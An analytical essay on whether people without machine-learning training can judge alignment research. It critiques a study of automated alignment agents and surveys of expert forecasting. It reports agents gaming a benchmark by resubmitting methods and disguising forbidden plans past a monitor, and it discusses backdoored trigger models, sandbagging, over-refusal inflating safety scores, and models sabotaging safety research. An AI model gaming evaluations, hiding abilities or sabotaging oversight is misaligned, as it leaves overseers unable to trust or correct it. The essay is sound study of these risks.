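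The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score through random variation. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal its intentions.

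The comparison with human researchers needs more care. Chen and colleagues paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. These people had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the study team then implemented their ideas. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

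However, the human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Chen and colleagues therefore see this as evidence for dividing the work rather than as a direct comparison, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find. They also warn that the highest of 150 noisy scores is probably too high. For example, if 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of three points, the winner would look about eight points better than it was. The unseen benchmark is more trustworthy because the agents couldn't pick out lucky scores on it.

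Anthropic's summary makes the contrast look larger than it is. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, with the average for ideas from six people. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal somewhere above 60%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without failing a check for lost capabilities, so the agents had little to beat.

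In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't show human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same published research. A careful reader could notice most of these problems with the human comparison without knowing any machine learning.

### Whether the tests measure the right thing

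To test their own method, Chen and colleagues scored one team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, which is when a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed 2% of the gap on a second test of the same failure and made the model worse on a third.

A model can also look safer by refusing more often. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmful requests, some methods scored very well because the model had started refusing harmless requests too, in the worst case agreeing to only 6% of them. The researchers had a separate check that rejected such methods, but someone had to know about the problem to add the check. ML experience is valuable here because people who train models already know many of the ways to get a good score for a bad reason.

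The results also look weaker on a different kind of test. Petri is an auditing tool in which one AI talks with the model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A judge then grades the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The best method for reducing deception closed about 82% of the gap on the benchmarks used to rank the methods. In the audits, it lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way to a perfect 1. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a model that scores 5.7 is clearly still misbehaving in some conversations. A method from the middle of the ranking did better, at 5.4, so the later gains on the benchmarks may not have made the model any more honest. Chen and colleagues don't settle on an explanation because they audited only four methods for each of two failures.

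The check for lost capabilities was also fairly loose, rejecting a method only if a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on a test of following detailed instructions fell for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if every score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The ten aren't fully independent, though, because some involve the same model. Anthropic's statement that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong. Chen and colleagues' own phrase, "largely preserving general capability", is more accurate.

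The meaning of "deception" also matters. In this study, it means that a model knows a fact but says something false when a user pressures it. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from a model lying because it was told to, and warn that a fix for one may not work for the other. Many alignment researchers worry most about a capable system that hides its goals from its developers. We might learn something about that by studying a small model that gives in to a pushy user, but using the same word for both isn't evidence that we can.

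### Empirical and conceptual research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can check empirical research by running more experiments and seeing whether the predictions come true, but they mostly have to judge conceptual research by thinking and arguing about it. His examples of conceptual work include identifying ways that AI could become dangerous and making the overall case that a system is safe. Einstein's theory of relativity wouldn't count as conceptual in this sense, although it took a great deal of thought, because experiments could test it. Carlsmith also describes an easier kind of task, judged only by whether a number went up. Most of the August study is of this kind.

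He is fairly hopeful about empirical alignment research because people have a good record of judging work in fields such as biology and physics. Their record in philosophy and in predicting the distant future is much worse. He quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment. Although both were honest, their audience couldn't work out who was right.

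Carlsmith expects that building safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will take a good deal of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can first use mostly empirical work to build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers. That AI could then run many experiments on ways of checking arguments, which would help with the conceptual research.

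A critic objected that ordinary experiments already rely on conceptual work. The critic had found two estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would give the same two answers, and someone who trusted only experiments might conclude that the result depends on the method. The critic thought one of the methods was measuring something else, such as how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Some alignment experiments probably have the same problem, which repeating them won't reveal.

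Carlsmith replied that he had defined conceptual research by the tools available for evaluating it, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. Once somebody suggests that an experiment measures the wrong thing, others can often test the suggestion. The critic answered that this works only if somebody makes the suggestion. If an AI reviewer points out a flaw, a person can usually check it, but if the reviewer says the paper looks fine, the person can't easily tell whether the reviewer missed something. Carlsmith thought this was a real difficulty, but that research on AI capabilities would face it too.

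Carlsmith's distinction still holds, but the objection shows that a single study can contain both kinds of work. In the August study, people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before deciding that it measured the intended failure. Experiments then showed which methods improved the score. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version contrasts evaluations chosen in advance with open-ended human judgement, which is more accurate because fallible humans chose the benchmarks. Its title also drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

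### Whether the result will hold in more capable systems

The August study has some evidence on this. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on somewhat larger models and also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

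This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score, so the audit wasn't an independent test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An ML researcher could guess better than most people whether it would, and could test this in current models, but nobody can yet test it in the systems people worry about most.

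Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, has argued that the difficulty of judging progress on alignment will become a serious obstacle. He considered a scenario in which AGI arrives soon, looks much like current models, and builds and aligns its own successor, which does the same in turn. At some point, he thinks, a model will be able to build its successor but not align it, because progress on alignment is harder to verify than progress on capabilities. People can easily check whether a system is extremely capable by asking it to make a trillion dollars. To check that it is aligned, they have to tell a system that means well from one that is tricking them, and this gets harder as the system gets smarter.

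Gao doesn't think the difference is so clear for today's models, because developers also game capability benchmarks. Spending more on alignment research wouldn't help much if nobody could tell which research was good. He thinks one way out might be to look for a property that is stronger than alignment but easier to check. If such a property exists, developers could use extra computing power to achieve it. He also says the scenario made him less dismissive of work on current models, because if AGI will look like them, aligning them is real progress on the first step.

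Carlsmith replies to a related argument, that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it had the chance. He agrees that this experiment is off-limits, but says that evidence can support predictions about situations nobody has tested. For example, he can be confident before handing his friend Bob a knife that Bob won't stab him. This is a fair point, but we know a great deal about how people like Bob behave around knives. We have no similar experience of superintelligence, so Carlsmith's argument depends on how much a superintelligence will resemble the systems we can test.

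Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tries to find weaknesses in its alignment work, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", but he argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the difficult part lies ahead. In the discussion that followed, he said his main worry was that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research, perhaps just by reversing the sign of an experimental result. The model wouldn't need to be capable of taking over the world itself, because it could help train a successor that shared its goals and leave the takeover to that model. He put the chance of catastrophe from each of the scenarios that worry him below 50%.

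Another researcher read the same evidence more hopefully. On this view, models learn mostly from human writing, so making them ruthless would take a lot of training. Each model can help align a successor that is only slightly smarter, and developers can learn from failures along the way. Developers can also read a model's written reasoning and use probes to look for signs of deception in its internal activity. The researcher expected sabotage to show up in either the reasoning or the probe results.

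Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and that it had a reasonable chance of working. He objected that AI progress is exponential, so the gap between successive models may grow, making it harder for each to oversee the next. His critics answered that whether progress is exponential depends on the units. METR's time horizon grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly, as does Epoch AI's index of benchmark performance. Neither metric captures how hard it is for one model to supervise the next, so they can't settle this part of the disagreement.

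They also disagreed about what to do once a probe finds a problem. The more hopeful researcher would train the model until the probe stopped finding it, and said that a study by Cundy and Gleave had made them much less worried about the side effects. Hubinger thinks this could teach the model to hide the problem. More experiments would help here, because researchers can create "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw, and see whether a treatment removes the flaw or conceals it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Hubinger values them as "a testing ground for iteration". But a deliberate flaw may be easier to remove than one that develops by itself.

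The two sides mostly agree about today's models. Hubinger reported that Anthropic still relies heavily on people to catch alignment problems, and the more hopeful researcher accepted this as evidence against their own view. The two sides disagree about how much success with today's models tells us about later ones, and people who know far more machine learning than most readers ever will haven't settled that question.

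### Whether it lowers the overall risk

Even a result that holds in more capable systems might do little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. It depends on how much of the risk comes from failures that the method can fix. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI and that a new method will halve the risk from failures that benchmarks can detect. If those failures account for a fifth of the total, the overall risk falls to 9%. If they account for four fifths, it falls to 6%. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

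Hubinger has said that if alignment only required training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, it would be at the easy end of the range and he wouldn't expect people to fail. The August study mostly covers such behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and others may appear only after days of unsupervised work. The agents need quick feedback, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability on these problems.

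The study could still reduce the risk indirectly. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so companies could use agents for the measurable problems while people worked on the others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), about an earlier experiment, raises the question of how alignment can keep up when AI is already helping to build its successors. Cheap automated research is one possible answer. But good scores might make a company feel safe enough to release a model sooner, which could cancel out the benefit.

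Knowing machine learning doesn't help much in predicting how companies will respond. One reader of Hubinger's argument didn't share his confidence even about the easy case, because governments and developers might not take the danger seriously enough to do what was needed. Someone who has worked at a regulator or studied industrial accidents may have better reasons for their view on this than someone who trains models.

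### Holding a view of alignment with little machine learning

A person who knows little ML can form an inside view of some parts of alignment, but not all, and defer to others on timelines. Following Gao's argument takes no mathematics, and forecasting involves chip prices and benchmark data that most people will never study.

A lawyer who has read the August paper carefully but has never trained a model can see that the human researchers had one attempt and the agents had about 150. She can ask whether giving in to a pushy user is the kind of deception that matters, and explain why a capable system might be hard to test. She probably can't tell whether further training would undo the improvement, or whether a method that works on a model with two billion parameters is likely to work on a much larger one. If she concludes that the study is reassuring because its methods worked on larger models,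 she is deferring to Chen and colleagues on the most important step.

She may also be deferring if she reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose she gives the study no weight because she thinks advanced models will recognise tests and behave well only during them. Whether they will, and whether developers can prevent it, are partly ML questions, and researchers have evidence on them that she can't easily evaluate. On her own, she can defend only the conditional claim that good test results mean little if models can recognise tests.

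Her view of alignment will also depend partly on the timeline she borrows. Present results are more relevant if AGI arrives soon and resembles current models. Suppose she gives today's alignment methods a 60% chance of working on AGI that arrives before 2030, but only 20% if it arrives later and works differently. If she defers to a forecaster who puts the chance of AGI before 2030 at 50%, her overall estimate is 40%. If the forecaster says 80%, it is 52%. She can keep the two conditional estimates as her own and defer only on the date.

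The parts of alignment that are easiest to enter without ML are mostly conceptual, and people working on them get little feedback on whether their arguments are right. An ML researcher with a bad idea about training may find out within a week because the experiment fails, while the lawyer could believe a bad argument about superintelligence for years. She would benefit from showing her reasoning to people who disagree with each other, and from asking someone with ML experience which of her steps an experiment could already test.

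## How well machine learning experts have judged alignment research

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether machine learning experts judge alignment research better than other people do. The closest evidence is unfavorable to the experts. Safety researchers didn't expect one of the most important results of 2025, experienced researchers did no better than chance at guessing which of two methods would work, and most AI experts in a survey barely knew some basic ideas about AI risk. But the studies are small, and each result has another plausible explanation.

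An expert can misjudge alignment work because they don't understand how training affects models, have never studied the arguments about advanced AI, or can't see the model and its training data. A machine learning course helps mainly with the first problem.

### A result that surprised safety researchers

Emergent misalignment happens when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, discovered it by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They trained GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, further on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that hackers could exploit. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but when they asked it to rate its own alignment,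 it gave itself only 40 out of 100.

They then asked it harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. Some of its answers included praise for Nazis or claims that AI should enslave humans. Its answers were malicious 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original model almost never gave malicious answers.

Many people said online that this result was obvious. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, replied that his team had surveyed researchers before publishing. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post that collected the reactions, quotes his description of the survey. Respondents rated how surprising they would find each result in a long list that mixed the real results with other possible ones. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The respondents were AI safety researchers, according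 to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, so they should have known the relevant arguments as well as anyone.

This is fairly good evidence against the people who claimed to have known all along, because the respondents didn't know which results were real. It's weaker evidence about how well researchers predict. Evans didn't say in his announcement how many had answered, and a rating of surprise isn't a probability. A specific detail is also less likely than the general outcome it belongs to, so a researcher could have thought it quite possible that the model would become less well behaved and still have been astonished that it praised Hitler. Nobody gave the same list to people without machine learning knowledge, who might have been just as surprised.

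Surprising results are also more likely to become famous. Suppose safety researchers are perfectly calibrated and see 200 experiments a year, each with a 5% chance of a result they would call highly surprising. They will still be highly surprised about ten times a year, so one famous surprise doesn't show that researchers are badly calibrated.

They may even have been right to think the result unlikely, because it depends on details that are hard to guess in advance. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the same model, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code. When Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, without changing the content, the effect of the training fell by 52.5% on average. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after seeing just a few good examples, mostly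 because of a difference in the length of the responses. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Models can give misaligned answers even when their training data isn't malicious. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports misaligned answers at rates of 5.88% after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones, and compares these with an earlier figure of 4.01% for misaligned code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect under a range of conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models, so it isn't specific to one dataset.

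Explanations made after the fact can also be wrong. In the original experiments, the misalignment disappeared when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. *On Emergent Misalignment* explains this by saying that the model had been learning to do wrong on purpose, and writing bad code for a class isn't wrong. But in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on an educational version of the data gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8% of the time, against 1.8% to 5.3% for models trained on ordinary insecure code. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the educational version may not be worse, but there is no sign that it removed the misalignment.

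Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is predictable after all. They took 822 prompts from a public chatbot site and measured how close each was to the training data in the original model's internal activity. Closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers after training, with an average correlation between distance and malice of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reported the layer of each model where the relationship was strongest, which makes the correlation look a little stronger, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

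This method predicts which questions will get the worst answers once someone has chosen data that causes misalignment. The researchers in Evans's survey had a harder task, since they had to judge from only a description of the experiment whether anything would go wrong at all. Li and colleagues also had more than a year of other people's results to work from.

### Guessing which method will work

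A better test of research judgement is to ask for predictions that can be checked. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this with pairs of methods from published papers. Each question described a research goal and two methods, and the forecaster had to say which method had won on more of the benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the part of machine learning that deals with text. Five researchers answered the questions on each of five topics, one of which was alignment. About two thirds had published on their topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each answer, and Wen and colleagues took each group's majority vote. They compared these votes with the answers of a version of GPT-4.1 that could search older papers. They had trained this model on 6,000 earlier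 pairs with the answers included.

| Forecaster | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 pairs | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | The same 45 pairs | 60.0% |
| Trained AI system | The same 45 pairs | 64.4% |
| Trained AI system | All 1,585 test pairs | 77% |
| Trained AI system | 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The experts were right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, while random guessing would get 50%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 63%, so they might have had some real ability, though probably not a lot. The AI system got only seven more pairs right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the system can predict results at all is much stronger, because it comes from 1,585 pairs.

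Wen and colleagues chose the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores, so the 60% those experts got isn't evidence of skill. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best scorer would get about 69% on average. The experts agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict, with each siding with the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people guessing at random. They seem to have shared some intuitions that didn't help. One may have been a preference for sophisticated methods, since they often picked the more mathematically complex idea when it was the one that failed.

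*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of task, assumes that researchers routinely form useful intuitions about which ideas will work. That may be true of researchers who spend weeks on a project, but the experts in Wen's study showed little sign of such intuitions in nine minutes.

The questions were also unusually hard. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and their own system did 13 points worse on them than on the full set. The experts had never practised this task with feedback. Extensive knowledge of machine learning wasn't enough for GPT-4.1, which got only about 52% before it was trained on thousands of past comparisons with the answers, and that training improved its score. A researcher might improve in the same way, but few get to guess the results of thousands of experiments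 and find out how they did.

(The 52% is slightly better than it looks. Wen and colleagues asked the AI systems each question twice, with the two methods in a different order, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. A system that guessed afresh each time would get 25%.)

The study provides very little evidence about how well experts judge alignment research. At most 12 of the 45 pairs were about alignment, and all of them concerned benchmark scores. Someone could predict those scores perfectly without knowing whether the benchmark measures the right thing or whether the method will work on a more capable system, and these are two of the four questions that matter in judging progress on alignment. Scores may also be harder to predict for safety than for capability, since the forecasters in Steinhardt's first contest underestimated AI's abilities but overestimated its robustness.

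*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the right question. It introduced a set of more than 5,000 forecasting questions, each of which specifies a model, a training dataset and a type of failure, such as flattery or deception. The forecaster estimates how likely the training is to make that failure noticeably more common.

When asked directly, leading AI models did about as well as guessing. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% right and Claude Fable 5 got 51.0%. A purpose-built system got 69.7%. It used an AI to rate how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour, and a simple formula to combine those ratings with how often the failure had appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the model already was to it.

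This is a modest improvement. The answer was yes for about 22% of the original test questions. A forecaster who gave 22% every time would have a Brier score of about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78), compared with the system's 0.134. The system's predictions also concern answers to multiple-choice questions. When the researchers removed the examples it had flagged from a real training dataset, the resulting models usually did better on those questions, but in longer conversations they were hardly better than models trained on the full dataset.

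All the forecasters in that comparison were AI systems, so we don't know how people would do. We could easily find out by giving a few hundred of the questions to alignment researchers, other machine learning researchers and people from neither group, with the same datasets to read. If the alignment researchers did much better than the other machine learning researchers, knowledge of alignment would matter. If both groups of researchers did equally well and the outsiders were near chance, general machine learning skill would probably be enough.

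### Whether AI experts know the arguments

An expert can understand model training well and still know little about alignment. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people how familiar they were with four AI safety ideas. Two thirds were academic researchers, and the rest mostly worked in industry or on AI safety.

| Idea | What it means | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
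|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI with almost any goal tends to want some of the same things, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

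In the paper's detailed results, 21% of these experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and at least another 16% knew a little about it. These results don't support the often repeated claim in the paper's summary that only 21% had heard of it.

Respondents could also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. About half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives toward self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Some didn't know machine learning terms either. For instance, 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, the standard name for fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data.

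Respondents who knew the safety ideas tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

The survey doesn't show that, though it may be true of some sceptics. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of that correlation could also arise because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

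A few safety researchers could have produced most of the correlation. They made up 9% of the sample and mostly came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study. They rated "catastrophic risks from AI are overstated" at 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they averaged 3.5 on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale and the others averaged 1.2, the correlation for the whole sample would be about −0.2 even if familiarity and opinion were unrelated among the other 91%. Those familiarity averages are guesses, but they roughly fit the overall results.

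As an experiment, Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about AI or other technology and one an ordinary news article. He then asked for their opinions again, and these had hardly changed. If scepticism were mostly due to ignorance, one might expect the warnings to have had more effect. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each reading, and a few minutes of reading may be too little to test the idea.

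Many sceptics probably disagree about timelines rather than alignment. In the survey, 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Someone with those views could accept every argument that superintelligence would be dangerous and still see no reason to study the dangers now.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, the typical machine learning researcher knows even less about AI safety than the table suggests. The survey is decent evidence that machine learning experts don't automatically know about alignment, but weak evidence about what they would think if they did.

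### What an expert can't see from outside

Some mistakes have nothing to do with a person's expertise. Truthful AI also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. These models gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. Even an excellent machine learning researcher could chat with such a model for a week and see nothing wrong, while someone who had read the training data might guess the trigger.

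Even without a trigger, a short test can miss the problem. If a model gives a malicious answer to 5.9% of questions, and the answers are independent, the chance that ten questions all get harmless answers is 0.941¹⁰, or about 54%. With 50 questions it falls to about 5%. Anyone who can ask 50 questions and read the replies could therefore have a better chance of finding the problem than an expert who asked ten.

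In *Alignment Forecasting*, differences between datasets explained more of the variation in outcomes than differences between models or between types of failure. An outsider who can't see what a company trained its model on is missing what seems to be the most useful information. The purpose-built forecaster may have done better partly because it could search all 1,000 examples in each dataset, while the models that did badly were given only 100. But it also had the record of earlier experiments.

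Access doesn't guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had specialist auditors judge whether each of five models was hiding its abilities. The auditors were right about only one model, and about two after they were given more access, though another team had designed the models to fool them. A gain of one model is far too small to show how much the extra access helped. But the auditors do this for a living, so a lack of machine learning skill is unlikely to explain their failure.

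Lack of access to the evidence is often the first obstacle for a reader who wants to judge a company's claims about alignment. For example, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November report.

### Specialists who disagree and change their minds

People with both technical skill and knowledge of alignment still disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own models of the world rather than defer to others, and found the field more divided than an outsider might think.

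Seven of them expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of the four, recalled that people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. He thought people might be making the same mistake with language models. Two of the seven thought it made sense to plan for language models anyway, because researchers can already study them, unlike a system that nobody has invented.

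Seven also broadly accepted the usual story of catastrophe, in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. When asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, respondents gave very different answers. Common complaints included relying too much on theory, helping the leading AI companies and not thinking independently enough.

The interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone, so when seven people accepted a claim, some of the other ten may not have been asked about it. Everyone interviewed took the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, though several interviewees criticised it. A sample of 17 can show that experts disagree, but not how common each view is. Some of these opinions will have changed since early 2024.

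Specialists can also agree that a result is real and draw opposite conclusions from it. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta Magazine that emergent misalignment was clear evidence of a huge problem that nobody can yet solve. His reason was how little training it took to undo a model's good behaviour. Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic, thought it was possibly "the best AI news of 2025 so far". He took it as a sign that a model's good qualities are tied together, so AI might stay useful and fairly well behaved for longer before becoming dangerous. He didn't expect this to last in superintelligent systems, and admitted he wouldn't have predicted the result.

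Both readings are plausible. If good qualities are linked, training one may strengthen the others, and damaging one may damage them all.

One alignment researcher has said that, after finishing a training programme in the field, they thought language models were basically safe because such models only simulate the kinds of text they learned from. They thought the danger came from reinforcement learning, and that a small amount of extra training could turn a language model into a superhuman research assistant without making it dangerous. They said so in a public talk to people learning about alignment.

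The researcher later decided that they had paid too much attention to the leading technology of the moment and to ideas popular around them. They thought their main mistake was reasoning from what current models were like. An AI that can do original research has to choose actions for their expected results and keep going when something gets in the way, so it must have goals in some sense, however its developers trained it. The researcher had known enough about language models to see that they mostly lacked such goals, and had wrongly assumed that much more capable models would lack them too.

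The new view may also be wrong. The researcher had changed their mind because of an argument, but others who had read the same argument disagreed. One critic replied that a very capable AI might be able to pursue goals without having a single goal that it pursues everywhere. Another thought the researcher's old position was closer to the truth, because people might get a lot of safety research out of AI that is only about as capable as humans. A third asked what observations had persuaded the researcher, and suggested an experiment to test whether language models work as simulators.

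The insecure-code experiment counts against one part of the old belief, since a little extra training changed GPT-4o's behaviour a lot. But the retrained models were inconsistent and showed no sign of pursuing a plan, so the experiment can't settle whether an AI capable of original research would need goals of its own.

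## How much machine learning to learn

How much machine learning to learn depends mostly on what a person will do with it. For someone who only wants a better AI timeline, studying is worth the time if the result could change a decision, but many decisions would be the same either way. Someone who will train models or choose research directions needs to learn much more, but they would need it for their work regardless of when advanced AI arrives.

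### When a better estimate would change nothing

The value of information is how much a person can expect to gain by learning something before making a decision. It equals the expected result of choosing after studying minus the expected result of choosing now. If the person would make the same choice whatever they learned, the value is zero.

A first-year university student worked through an example in a 2026 essay on career planning. One path was a sprint, which meant learning ML full-time and trying to contribute to alignment as soon as possible. The slow path was to stay at university, build foundations and perhaps bring other people into the field. The student gave each path an invented number of units of impact:

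| | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Slow path | 0 | 50 |

If p is the probability of short timelines, the sprint has an expected value of 5p + 2(1 − p) and the slow path has an expected value of 50(1 − p). When p is 50%, that is 3.5 for the sprint and 25 for the slow path. The two are equal when p is 48/53, so the sprint is the better choice only if the student is more than about 91% sure of short timelines.

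Suppose the student starts with a 50% probability of short timelines and thinks that studying ML could move it anywhere from 30% to 80%. At 30% the slow path is ahead by 35 units to 2.9, and at 80% it is still ahead by 10 to 4.4. The student would stay at university either way, so studying ML wouldn't help with this decision. A perfect forecast would raise the expected result only from 25 to 27.5, because it would help only if timelines were short, when the student would get 5 units instead of none.

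The estimate that the slow path yields 50 units under medium timelines matters much more than the date. If it yielded 20 units, the student would switch at 78%, and if it yielded 10, at 62%. At 7 units the two paths would tie at 50%. Spending an afternoon asking people who have run student groups what came of those groups would probably improve this decision more than taking an ML course. One reader who works outside AI thought the essay also paid too little attention to personal interest. In their experience, the people who had achieved the most were naturally drawn to their subject. A student who loves ML might get more than 5 units from the sprint, and one who dislikes it might give up after a year.

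Study becomes valuable when the payoffs are closer. If the slow path yields 1 unit under short timelines and 6 under medium ones, the expected results are:

| Probability of short timelines | Sprint | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 4.1 | 2.5 |

A student whose estimate is 50% can expect at most 3.5 units without more information. Suppose studying is equally likely to move the estimate to 70% or 30%. The student would sprint in one case and take the slow path in the other, for an average of (4.1 + 4.5) / 2, or 4.3 units. Studying is therefore worth 0.8 units, before accounting for the time and effort it takes.

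The two possible estimates have to average 50%. A student who expects the study to raise the estimate on average should raise it now.

### Paying for study with the same time

How long someone can spend studying machine learning depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive, which is what they are studying to find out. They can still calculate what they would lose by studying, using the probabilities they hold at the start.

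Suppose, in the example with the closer payoffs, that the student has 24 months of useful work under short timelines and 120 under medium ones, and that each month of study uses up one of them. Of the 4.3 units, 1.9 come from the cases where timelines are short and 2.4 from the cases where they are medium. Six months of study costs a quarter of the 1.9 and a twentieth of the 2.4, or about 0.6 altogether. The student ends up with 3.7, slightly better than the 3.5 from choosing immediately. After about eight months, the cost would exceed the gain. (The true limit is a little later, because the sprint begins with learning ML anyway.)

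A student who starts at 80% has reason to study for much less time. Suppose there is a four in five chance that study will move them to 90%, and a one in five chance that it will move them to 40%. Only the drop to 40% would change their choice, and the study is worth just 0.16 units, about as much as they lose by spending a single month on it. Half a year of checking is therefore hardest to justify for the people most worried about short timelines.

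Someone can adopt another person's timeline, use it to limit how long they study, and start with the quickest checks. Comparing a few forecasters and redoing METR's date arithmetic takes an evening or two. If that moves their estimate toward the point where they would choose differently, they can study for a few more weeks and recalculate; otherwise, they can stop. The quick checks should come first because the adopted timeline may be badly wrong, and a person who wrongly believes that AGI is 40 years away would see no harm in a three-year course.

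Another approach is to choose a planning assumption and keep it for a while. One senior AI safety researcher decided to act as if there were four years before AI progress should substantially change how he spent his time, and three more before AI made the world unrecognisable.

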